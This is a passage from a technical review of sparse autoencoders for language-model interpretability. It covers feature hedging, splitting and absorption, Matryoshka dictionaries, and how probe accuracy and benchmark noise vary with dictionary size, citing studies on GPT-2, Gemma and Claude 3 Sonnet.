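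A full SAE also has an offset, which can represent the average amount of f₂. The atom then only has to represent the difference that f₁ makes. If the code records only whether f₁ is present, squared error is lowest when the atom's f₂ component equals the probability of f₂ when f₁ is present minus its probability when f₁ is absent. The table compares this calculation with the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained, with f₁ present in 25% of inputs.

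| Relationship | Chance of f₂ with f₁ | Chance of f₂ without f₁ | Calculated f₂ component | f₂ in the trained atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| f₂ only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Positive, about a quarter of the f₁ component |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive, unless the L1 penalty is strong |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

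The calculation leaves out the L1 penalty, which matters in the third case. An encoder that responds to f₂ is also active when f₂ occurs alone, and a strong penalty on this activity adds more to the loss than responding to f₂ removes.

With a second atom, the SAE recovered both features exactly in the positively and negatively correlated cases. The second atom reconstructs f₂ whenever f₂ is present, so any f₂ left in the first atom would only add error. But adding atoms doesn't solve the case where f₂ occurs only with f₁, because the second atom then replaces hedging with absorption (described below).

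To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 atoms on Gemma 2 2B. They then added 64 atoms to each SAE and continued training it, and also trained a copy without the new atoms on the same text. If the old atoms contained parts of concepts that now have their own atoms, they should lose those parts. They measured how far the old atoms moved, compared with those in the copy, within the space spanned by the 64 new atoms. They then subtracted the movement within the span of 64 random directions.

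The score was far higher for dictionaries with 4,096 atoms or fewer than for larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536. K affected it much more than s did. A small positive score may not reflect hedging, though, because random directions are a weak baseline. New atoms and ordinary drift in old atoms probably both tend towards directions in which the activations vary.

In a case that was easier to interpret, Chanin and colleagues added a single atom to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to represent links to CSS files, which set the styling of a web page. The old atom that lost the most in the new atom's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. The "rel" atom had apparently contained part of the CSS concept until that concept had its own atom.

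### Splitting into special cases

A larger dictionary can replace a general atom with several specific ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example in which an atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into atoms for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask) reports that a dictionary of 768 atoms for GPT-2 had one weekday atom, while a dictionary of 49,152 had separate atoms for individual days. The weekday atom was close to the average of the day atoms.

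Training for sparsity encourages a dictionary to split general concepts into more specific ones. For example, if the activation for a comma is f₁ + f₂, where f₁ is "punctuation mark" and f₂ is what distinguishes a comma from other marks, separate atoms for f₁ and f₂ each need a weight of 1. A single atom along f₁ + f₂ needs a weight of 1.41, which reduces the number of active atoms from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty by 29% without changing the error. Once every punctuation mark has such an atom, the dictionary no longer needs one for punctuation in general.

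Splitting a concept need not be a problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two atoms for tokens starting with the letter L in a Gemma Scope dictionary, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. They point out that either the pair or a single atom may be more useful, depending on the context, and that a researcher can easily identify both atoms.

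### Absorption leaves gaps in general atoms

Absorption is harder to notice because the general atom remains in the dictionary and seems to have a clear meaning, even though it does not activate on some inputs it should cover.

Let f₁ now be "starts with S" and f₂ be "short", where f₁ is present whenever f₂ is. In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues gave the general feature a frequency of 25% and the specific one 5%. Two different dictionaries can each reconstruct these inputs perfectly.

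| | Separate atoms | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| First atom | f₁ | f₁ |
| Second atom | f₂ | (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |
| Code for "sand" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Average active count | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sum of weights | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |

The second dictionary has the same error and a sparser code, so its training loss is lower, but its "starts with S" atom does not activate on "short". A plain ReLU encoder can compute this code exactly, using the rows f₁ − f₂ and √2·f₂. On "short", the first row gives 1 − 1 = 0. The "starts with S" atom still has the correct direction, so someone who inspects only the directions would miss the gap.

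TopK creates a similar incentive, even though it has no penalty to reduce. When the first atom is inactive, another atom can take its place among the s active ones and reduce the error elsewhere.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four atoms on artificial data with four features. When the features were independent, it recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

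The same pattern appears in a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 atoms and s = 59. One atom is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a "short" atom is active instead. The "short" atom's direction has only about a fifth of the general atom's alignment with a linear probe for "starts with S". But its weight on "short" is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

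An intervention showed that the model uses this contribution. The researchers prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and set individual atoms to zero. Removing the "short" atom hurt the correct answer far more than removing any other atom. After they took the "starts with S" direction out of that atom, removing the rest had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues then measured absorption across all 26 letters. They looked for tokens that a linear probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main atoms for the letter. They counted such a token as absorbed if one atom had a clearly larger effect on the model's answer than the rest and was aligned with the probe. The absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with a lower s, and some absorption occurred in every SAE they tested.

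The measure doesn't count partial absorption, in which the general atom is active but too weak, so it probably underestimates absorption for spelling. It is less clear how common absorption is for other concepts, because spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy in which every word has exactly one first letter.

Dead atoms can also hide absorption. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) initially reported in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, that ReLU dictionaries had less absorption than other types. After improving the training, they found that ReLU dictionaries had the most. They attribute the earlier result to a high share of dead atoms.

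### Splitting has no natural end

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that hedging, splitting and absorption follow from the training objective, even when the encoder isn't at fault. The paper analyses dictionaries with an L1 penalty and the best possible codes. In such a dictionary, no atom can be active only when another is active, unless the two point in the same direction. The dictionary therefore can't have one atom that is active for every dog and another that is active only for labradors. Splitting and absorption avoid this by making the atoms mutually exclusive. If "labrador" has no atom of its own, part of its direction has to enter the "dog" atom, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

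Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of atoms in a GPT-2 dictionary and found no violations on the kind of text used for training, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. The lack of a hierarchy in a dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the network has none, since the objective would remove it anyway.

The same objective keeps rewarding new atoms long after every concept has one. Suppose the loss is the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of the weights, and some input has a residual of length e. A new atom along that residual with a small weight a changes the loss on that input by

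−2ae + a² + 2λa

This is negative for a small enough a whenever e is larger than λ, so another atom can lower the training loss until every input's residual is at most λ. In the limit of very large dictionaries, an optimal solution has one atom per data point. Fewer are enough if several inputs lie on the same ray from the offset, because one atom can then represent them all with different weights. The number of atoms needed depends on the data and on λ, and it need not match the number of concepts in the network.

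### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary can also find concepts that a smaller one misses. To separate these from refinements of old concepts, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on activations from the middle of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 atoms. They then added atoms from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, a method they call stitching. An added atom should reduce the reconstruction error if it carries information the smaller dictionary lacks, and increase the error if it overlaps with existing atoms, because the reconstruction then includes the same information twice.

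Bussmann and Leask report the results of adding each atom from a 1,536-atom dictionary to a 768-atom one. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the atoms by direction. They called an atom novel if its cosine similarity with every atom in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. The others are called refined here (their term is "reconstruction latents").

| | Novel atoms | Refined atoms |
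|---|---|---|
| Total | 657 | 879 |
| Reduce the error | 628 | 281 |
| Increase the error | 29 | 598 |

One novel atom represents the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary, an atom for words such as "suggest" and "note", has a cosine similarity of only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel atoms to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, while a dictionary of 1,536 atoms trained from scratch had 18% less error than the smaller dictionary.

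Refined atoms mainly make the code sparser. When the researchers swapped groups of old atoms for their refined counterparts, the number of active atoms almost always fell, while the error often rose slightly. Across all the dictionaries, Bussmann and Leask estimate that about 35% of a larger dictionary's atoms are novel and 65% are refined. Random variation between training runs doesn't fully explain the novel share, because 94% of atoms have a close match in another dictionary of the same size.

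The division is still approximate. Nearly a third of the refined atoms in the table reduce the error, and Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.4 for Gemma Scope. The threshold also classifies combinations inconsistently. An atom that combines two perpendicular concepts equally, such as "blue" and "square", has a cosine of 0.71 with each and counts as refined, but one that combines three has a cosine of 0.58 and counts as novel, although it contains nothing new. Such atoms seem rare among the 657, since nearly all of them reduce the error, but they could be more common in larger dictionaries.

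Bussmann and Leask also built stitched dictionaries by collecting the novel atoms from dictionaries of each size and retraining their directions. One with about 40,000 atoms had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. But this doesn't show that stitching is better, because stitched dictionaries use far more atoms per input. One with 10,485 atoms used 110 per input, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288.

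### Atoms made of other atoms

Leask and colleagues tested whether atoms in large dictionaries are combinations of other directions by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms themselves. The meta-SAE reconstructs each of the 49,152 atom directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from an average of four of its 2,304 meta-atoms.

The atom for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposes into meta-atoms for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Absorption would produce the last of these. The meta-atoms closely resemble the atoms of an ordinary 3,072-atom dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Many atoms in the large dictionary therefore seem to combine concepts that a smaller one represents separately.

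Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of an atom's meta-atoms and asking which of five atoms they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the atom directions. The rest may include something specific to Einstein that the general concepts don't capture. The experiment shows that many atoms share interpretable parts, but it doesn't establish that the smaller dictionary's atoms are the network's basic units.

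### How rare a concept can be

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied coverage using dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million atoms for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The larger dictionaries had atoms for particular chemical elements that the smaller ones lacked. A concept was more likely than not to have its own atom once its frequency in the training data was above roughly one divided by the number of atoms in use.

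By this rule, a dictionary needs about a million working atoms to represent a concept that appears once in a million tokens, and about a billion for one that appears once in a billion. Dead atoms don't count, and only about 12 million atoms were in use in the largest dictionary. The rule is an empirical pattern from one model and a few kinds of named things, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

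Common concepts can split long before rare ones get an atom. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 100, and a tenth of those tokens belong to one special case. Giving the special case its own atom makes the code sparser on one token in 1,000. Giving an atom to a new concept that appears on one token in 10,000 reduces the error on a tenth as many tokens. The split therefore helps more often, but which atom training produces also depends on the sparsity penalty and the size of the error.

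A reader of Bussmann and Leask's post similarly concluded that, at any dictionary size, some concepts are already split too finely while others are too rare to have appeared yet. If so, no single K can give every concept the right level of detail.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once, like the Russian dolls of the name. For sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n = K, the loss is

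‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(K)‖²

where x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m atoms only. (The full loss also has a term for reviving dead atoms.) The first atoms have to reconstruct every input as well as they can without help from the rest, so they tend to learn general concepts. Later atoms can add detail.

This penalizes absorption. In the earlier example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "starts with S" atom. If that atom is inactive on "short", the dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the atom is active, the error is 1. Since "short" appears on 5% of inputs, absorption adds 0.05 to the average loss, and the small reduction in the sparsity penalty would have to exceed that for absorption to lower the total loss.

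Bussmann and colleagues show the effect on a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 atoms had one atom for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, that atom no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own atom. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 atoms kept the general atom intact and also had specific atoms for "Lily" and "Sue".

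They then trained Matryoshka dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with K = 65,536 and smaller dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 atoms nested inside. The table compares one of these with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary at s = 40, using the first-letter tests from SAEBench.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Atoms needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

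Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption by 90% compared with ordinary ones, but they leave 30% of the variance unexplained rather than 28% and take about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the language model, the Matryoshka dictionaries did about as well as the ordinary ones at higher values of s.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs depends on the dictionary size, K. Karvonen and colleagues tested dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 atoms. Absorption got worse with size for every other type of SAE they tested, while Matryoshka SAEs generally held steady or improved. Their lead was clearest at 65,000 atoms and may be small or absent in smaller dictionaries.

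Nesting has a side effect: the innermost dictionary is narrow, which makes it prone to hedging. In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues propose giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general atom's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common special cases, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary nearly removed both. When the special cases had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. On Gemma 2 2B, making each dictionary's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger one gave better results on most of their measures than either the standard Matryoshka loss or an ordinary SAE.

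Dead atoms are another problem. In tests on artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that Matryoshka dictionaries lost much of their advantage at low s, apparently because many atoms died.

Matryoshka training makes the choice of K less critical, but someone still has to choose the largest size, the sizes nested inside it, and s. For example, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, as trained with a Matryoshka loss. The versions it examines still come in two sizes (about 16,000 and 262,000 atoms) and three levels of sparsity.

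### Different sizes for different tasks

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of basic concepts, and that researchers should try several sizes and keep the one that suits their task. Karvonen and colleagues reached a similar view in their first round of tests, where no combination of K and s was best at everything. Someone who wants an overview of a model's concepts may prefer one weekday atom, while someone studying how the model calculates dates may need seven.

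This works well for splitting, since both levels of detail are legitimate, but less well for absorption and hedging. A "starts with S" atom that doesn't activate on "short" is unreliable for any task that needs to detect every S word, and a smaller dictionary reduces that problem only by mixing more concepts together. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right size for a given task, so a researcher still needs a separate test of whether the atoms do what the task requires.

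## Probe accuracy as the dictionary grows

A researcher with labelled examples can test directly whether a dictionary of a given size suits a task. If the task is to detect French text, for instance, a probe on the code shows how well the dictionary's atoms detect it.

Published results on how K affects probe accuracy seem to disagree, partly because researchers use three different tests. A probe on the whole code tests whether the dictionary keeps the information. A sparse probe with m atoms tests whether a few atoms carry it, and a single-atom probe tests whether one atom matches the label. The same dictionary can do very well with a whole-code probe and badly with a single-atom probe.

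### What each probe can detect

A linear probe on the whole code can do anything that a linear probe on the reconstruction can. Substituting x̂ = Dz + b into the probe gives

w·x̂ + a = (Dᵀw)·z + (w·b + a)

which is a linear function of the code. A property that is linearly readable from x can therefore get lost only in the error, x − x̂. A larger K helps by making the error smaller.

A probe on the code can even be more accurate than a linear probe on x. In the earlier example of two rare features stored in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, an atom that computes ReLU(h) tracks f₁ more accurately than any linear probe on h.

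A probe's high accuracy on the whole code is weak evidence that the atoms are meaningful, because a dictionary that has learned nothing can also produce it. For example, the dictionary could consist of d random, linearly independent directions and their opposites, where d is the dimension of x, with a plain ReLU. Since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, a probe can recover the inner product of x with every direction, and so all of x. High accuracy is stronger evidence when the code is sparse, because random atoms then lose much of the input.

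A sparse probe uses only a few atoms, so a larger K helps when it gives the labelled concept its own atom or removes other concepts from an atom that already tracks it. A larger K hurts when it splits the concept across several atoms. Suppose that half the test examples contain the concept and that the dictionary divides it into j equally common special cases, each detected perfectly by its own atom. A probe with m of these atoms detects a share m/j of the positive examples, so its accuracy is ½ + m/(2j) for m ≤ j.

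| Atoms sharing the concept (j) | Accuracy, m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 57% | 86% | 100% |
| 20 | 53% | 63% | 90% |

When one weekday atom splits into seven atoms for individual days, the accuracy of a single-atom probe for "weekday" falls from perfect to barely better than guessing, while the accuracy of a 16-atom probe doesn't change. Absorption also lowers single-atom accuracy, because the general atom doesn't activate on some of the words it should cover.

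A larger dictionary also contains more atoms that fit the training labels by chance. If an unrelated atom is active on five training examples, and the two labels are equally common, the chance that all five have the same label is 1 in 16. Among 1,000 such atoms, about 60 would seem to predict a label perfectly. With 20 active examples per atom, the chance drops to about 1 in 500,000.

This problem eventually stops growing as the dictionary gets larger. If each labelled example contributes the code of one token, n examples have about s·n non-zero entries in total, so at most about s·n different atoms can be active across them. With s = 114 and n = 20, the limit is about 2,280 atoms, whether the dictionary has 16,000 or a million.

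### A sweep from 16,000 to a million atoms

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran probes on Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 to a million atoms. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The texts were 5 to 1,024 tokens long.

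For each text, they took the activation of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary probes worked best, and encoded it with the dictionary. They then computed each atom's average weight on the positive and on the negative training examples, kept the m atoms with the largest difference, and fitted a logistic regression to the weights of those atoms. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

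With up to 1,024 training examples per task, dictionary size had little effect on the score. Averaged over all tasks and all values of m and s, smaller dictionaries did slightly better, but Kantamneni and colleagues describe the trend as having "almost 0 slope". Raising s or m improved the score more clearly.

The flat average could combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. The largest dictionaries may also have had too little training, which could mask a small benefit of size. Even so, any such benefit must be modest if using 64 times as many atoms leaves the average unchanged.

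The main question in the study was whether dictionaries help with probing at all. The researchers compared them with five methods that use the activations directly:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the leading principal components
- nearest neighbours
- boosted decision trees
- small neural networks

They tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved test-set performance when they chose the method with the best validation score for each task. The SAE probes used dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million atoms, each at its largest available s, with m = 16 or 128.

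SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as candidates slightly lowered the average test score. Because adding several SAE probes gives the procedure more chances to pick a probe that overfits, the researchers also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best ordinary one, and the SAE probe still did worse on average.

They had expected SAEs to help most when labels are scarce or unreliable, since a few meaningful atoms should be hard to overfit. So they repeated the comparison with 2 to 1,024 training examples, with 5% to 95% of the examples positive, and with up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes gave no improvement on average in any of these conditions. The results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B with a single dictionary of about 128,000 atoms.

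SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One atom from a dictionary of 131,000 identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 after the texts were translated into French. The atom did not activate on the French phrase. This is consistent with the dictionary having split the concept by language, but the test doesn't show whether a smaller dictionary would have had one atom for both languages.

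### Sweeps with fewer atoms per probe

Single-atom probes should be more sensitive to K, and their results vary more. Gao and colleagues reported that their single-atom probe loss generally improved as their dictionaries grew.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such trend with SAEBench. They used 35 tasks from five sources, covering professions in short biographies, product reviews, the language of parliamentary proceedings, programming languages and news topics. Each task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples of up to 128 tokens. They averaged each atom's weight over all the tokens of a text, then fitted a probe to the top 1, 2 or 5 atoms.

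The scores differed little between dictionaries of 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 atoms. In earlier tests on Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries were consistently worse for sparse probing in early layers, while results in later layers were mixed. They suggest that the layers may differ because later layers have more abstract features.

All the dictionaries in the main comparison were trained on the same 500 million tokens. By Gao and colleagues' scaling estimate, a dictionary of 65,000 atoms needs about six times as many tokens as one of 4,000. The large dictionaries were therefore at a disadvantage, but perhaps a small one, since most SAEBench scores for dictionaries of 16,000 atoms made most of their gains within the first 50 million tokens.

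Leask and colleagues isolated the effect of dictionary size better, because s stayed between 35 and 44 in all eight of their GPT-2 dictionaries. They tested probes that used the top atom or the top 50 atoms on eight datasets, including review sentiment and text language, and concluded that the effect of size is "complex and dataset dependent". GPT-2 is a small model, so some of the variation may come from how well it represents each label.

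| | Dictionary sizes | Active count s | Atoms per probe m | Effect of a larger K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16,000 to 1 million | Several for each size | 1 to several hundred | Almost none, slightly negative |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 4,000 to 65,000 | About 20 to 1,000 | 1, 2 and 5 | Small |
| Leask and colleagues | 768 to 98,304 | 35 to 44 | 1 and 50 | Varies by dataset |

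Changing the training method may matter more than changing K. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 atoms on Gemma 2 2B, with s from 40 to 640. They used the same directions to detect atoms and to reconstruct the input, after a learned linear transformation. Their main results concern this design and the number of atoms per probe, not the doubling of K. When a probe could use only a few atoms, their dictionaries beat earlier SAEs and the raw activations on SAEBench. The gains were marginal on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.

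Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues nevertheless say that improved SAEs have addressed the objections from that earlier study. The marginal gains on the same tasks are weak evidence for this. Their comparison also favours SAEs over raw activations by limiting the number of coordinates a probe can use, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues let their ordinary probes use every dimension.

In the same work, the researchers estimate how small changes at one layer affect the final layer, average this over 1,000 prompts, and apply the SVD to the resulting d × d matrix rather than to the activations, as is usual. Keeping only the 1,536 directions, out of 2,304, that most influence the final layer improved probes on the raw activations in SAEBench. Training a dictionary on these directions brought a slight further gain when the probe could use very few atoms and none when it could use more. This SVD ranks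 directions by their effect on the network's output, which seems more relevant to meaning than variance, but it still gives no way to choose the number of atoms.

### Why the results differ

The number of atoms per probe, m, explains part of the disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues average over values of m large enough for a probe to include the several atoms a concept has split into, so splitting has little effect on their scores, but it can lower the scores of single-atom probes.

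That makes the improvement Gao and colleagues saw at m = 1 more surprising, but their method favours large dictionaries in two ways. They take the lowest loss over all atoms, and adding candidates to a fixed set can't raise the minimum. They also use each atom's value before TopK, so an atom that misses the top s on some inputs still has a graded value there, which fills some of the gaps a sparse code would have.

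The effect of sparsity depends on m, the number of atoms the probe uses. A higher s makes atoms active on more of the inputs that contain their concept, but also on more inputs that don't. A probe with 128 atoms can use some of them to correct the false alarms of others, so it gains more from the extra detections than a single-atom probe, which can't make these corrections. This fits the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that higher s helps, and Karvonen and colleagues, who found that moderate values sometimes do best on sparse probing. However, the best single-atom scores in SAEBench came from ReLU dictionaries of 65,000 atoms with s above 200.

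Averaging over tokens can also restore much of the probe accuracy lost to splitting. Suppose seven atoms share the concept "French", and each is active on a random seventh of the tokens in French text. A probe that uses one atom and only the last token detects 14% of French texts. Over 20 tokens, the same atom is active at least once in 95% of them, so a benchmark that pools tokens may show no drop in accuracy when a dictionary splits the concept.

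Pooling across tokens affects how often SAE probes beat ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 60 of their tasks. When both used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes instead used each atom's maximum over the whole text, they won on 19.6%. Much of this gain came from using more of the text, since the figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token, through a learned weighted average.

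The choice of labels probably matters most for K. Benchmark tasks need many positive examples, so their labels are mostly common things, such as languages, professions and news topics. SAEBench requires at least a fifth of the examples in each task to be positive. Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb implies that 16,000 working atoms are enough for most concepts that appear more than about once in 16,000 tokens. A million atoms would help with much rarer concepts, which these benchmarks hardly test. Flat probe scores are therefore good evidence that common labels don't need a large K, but they reveal little about rare ones.

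### Where the accuracy goes

When an SAE probe does badly on a language model, the model may not represent the label, the dictionary may have lost it, or the label may be wrong. Artificial data can separate these explanations. *SynthSAEBench* builds activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Most features belong to hierarchies, like "golden retriever" within "dog", and some tend to occur together. An average input contains 34 features.

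Its main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of an atom's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the atom detects:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each atom, the benchmark finds the feature with the most similar direction and scores the atom as a detector of that feature. Logistic regression on the activations, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, reaches an average F1 of 0.974. The best dictionaries, Matryoshka dictionaries with 4,096 atoms, peak at about 0.88.

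If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.88 means that an atom misses 12% of its feature's occurrences and that 12% of its activations are false alarms. Both rates are below 4% for the supervised probes, so the features can be read accurately from the activations, and most of the loss in accuracy comes from going from the full activation to a single atom.

For most types of SAE, the form of the encoder can't explain why atoms have a lower F1 than the supervised probe. A JumpReLU atom is active when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, which is exactly how a logistic regression makes a yes-or-no decision. The same is true of ReLU dictionaries, and of BatchTopK dictionaries once they use a fixed threshold after training. An atom could in principle have the same weights and threshold as the supervised probe, and therefore the same F1. Training doesn't produce such an atom because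 the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity instead of detection.

Part of the gap probably comes from the small K. With 4,096 atoms for 16,384 features, the lowest error requires atoms that mix features. The comparison also isn't perfectly matched, since the features that best match the atoms need not be the 4,096 most common ones. The main comparison doesn't show how much of the gap a larger K would close, because all its dictionaries have the same size. *SynthSAEBench* defends the small size by arguing that real dictionaries also have fewer atoms than the network has features.

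Raising the active count s from 15 to 45 improved recall but lowered precision. No type of dictionary came close to the supervised probes at any value of s.

Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better detection either. One variant selects its atoms one at a time, each time subtracting what it has already explained. It had the lowest error, so someone choosing a dictionary by variance explained would have picked it, but its F1 scores were low. When the same number of features had to share fewer dimensions, its error fell further and its F1 got worse, because it had learned to exploit the accidental overlap between features.

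Mistakes on rare concepts lower F1 much more than they lower accuracy or AUC. The supervised probes have an accuracy of 99.98% and an AUC of 0.9999, but an F1 of 0.974. Most features are rare, and for a feature that occurs on one input in 1,000, a detector that always outputs "no" is already 99.9% accurate.

### Simpler baselines: PCA, ICA and random atoms

A sparse probe on an SAE should beat the same probe on directions that take less compute to find. SAEBench compares its SAEs with individual dimensions of the activation vector and with principal components. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, probes on individual dimensions reach 0.65 accuracy, and every SAE does significantly better. The SAEs' lead over PCA grows substantially as m rises from 1 to 5. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs capture concepts that require several atoms particularly well.

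PCA has 2,304 components for this model, fewer than the number of atoms in the smallest SAE. The comparison therefore does not separate two possible advantages of SAEs, having better directions and having more of them.

Independent component analysis (ICA), which is not among SAEBench's baselines, would help to separate the two. Like PCA, standard ICA returns at most d directions, but it chooses them so that the values along them are statistically independent and far from a bell curve. A rare feature meets the second condition because it is zero on most inputs and large on a few. If two such features are independent and point in directions 60° apart, ICA can find both, while PCA can match at most one because its directions are perpendicular. If three features lie in the same plane, neither method can give each one its own direction. If ICA nearly matched an SAE on single-atom probes, the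 extra atoms would be adding little accuracy on those labels.

The simplest baseline is a dictionary of random directions, which needs no training. Let w be the direction that separates a label best. On average, the best cosine similarity between w and any of K random atoms is at most

√(2 ln K / d)

For d = 2,304, the closest random atom to a probe direction w has a cosine with w of about 0.085 in a dictionary of 4,096 atoms and 0.110 in one of a million. Suppose activations vary equally in all directions within each class, and a probe along w classifies 98% of examples correctly. An atom with a cosine of 0.085 then classifies about 57% correctly, and one with a cosine of 0.110 about 59%. Using about 250 times as many random atoms gains two percentage points, so the number of atoms alone can't explain why one learned atom often matches a label well. Real activations vary much more in some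 directions than in others, so random atoms could do better or worse than these estimates on a particular label.

Another kind of control is an SAE trained on a network with random weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,000 atoms on Pythia-1B and on an untrained copy of it. Probes on the full activations were right 94% of the time for the trained model and 84% for the untrained copy, so many benchmark labels can be predicted from the words alone. The difference was clearer with sparse probes, where SAEs on the trained model did much better than SAEs on the untrained copy. The latter did about as well as the raw dimensions or worse.

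### Noise in the benchmarks

Small differences between dictionary sizes are hard to trust because the benchmarks are noisy and some of their labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences after noticing that the activations of one atom, from a dictionary of a million, often conflicted with labels that were wrong. For example, the dataset marks "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority answer differed from 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13%.

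If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect grammar detector will score only 75%. Wrong labels can also distort comparisons between probes. Measured against the corrected labels, logistic regression, an SAE probe with 128 atoms and the single atom were about equally accurate overall, but on the mislabelled sentences the single atom did best and logistic regression worst. A more flexible probe can learn the errors in its training labels, which will raise its score on a test set with the same kinds of errors.

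Other labels come with shortcuts. In a task to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, one atom reached an AUC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and the probes saw only the last token. Another atom scored about 0.99 on each of three different news topics, which it could hardly do by recognising the topics. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was responding to the length of the text. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain an atom for such a quirk, and its score would rise for a reason that has nothing to do with the labelled concept. (Logistic regression picked up the punctuation shortcut as well.)

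Chance adds further variation. With 1,000 test examples and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error on a single task is about one percentage point. Averaging over 35 tasks would reduce this to less than 0.2 points if the errors were independent, but the tasks come from only five sources, so their errors may be correlated.

Two training runs with the same K and s can produce dictionaries with different atoms. This variation comes from training and affects all the tasks at once, so more test data can't remove it. *SynthSAEBench* reports that SAEBench scores vary too much between runs to detect small improvements in design. Gao and colleagues also called their probe measure noisy, even with 61 tasks. With only one training run for each dictionary size, a difference of a point or so between two sizes could easily be due to the random seed.

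## Where variance explained misleads the choice

Variance explained can mislead the choice of K because it measures only how large a signal is. In many language models, the largest signal has little to do with the meaning of the text, while a rare concept may add almost no variance. The advantage of variance explained is that, unlike probe scores, it needs no labels and hardly changes between training runs.

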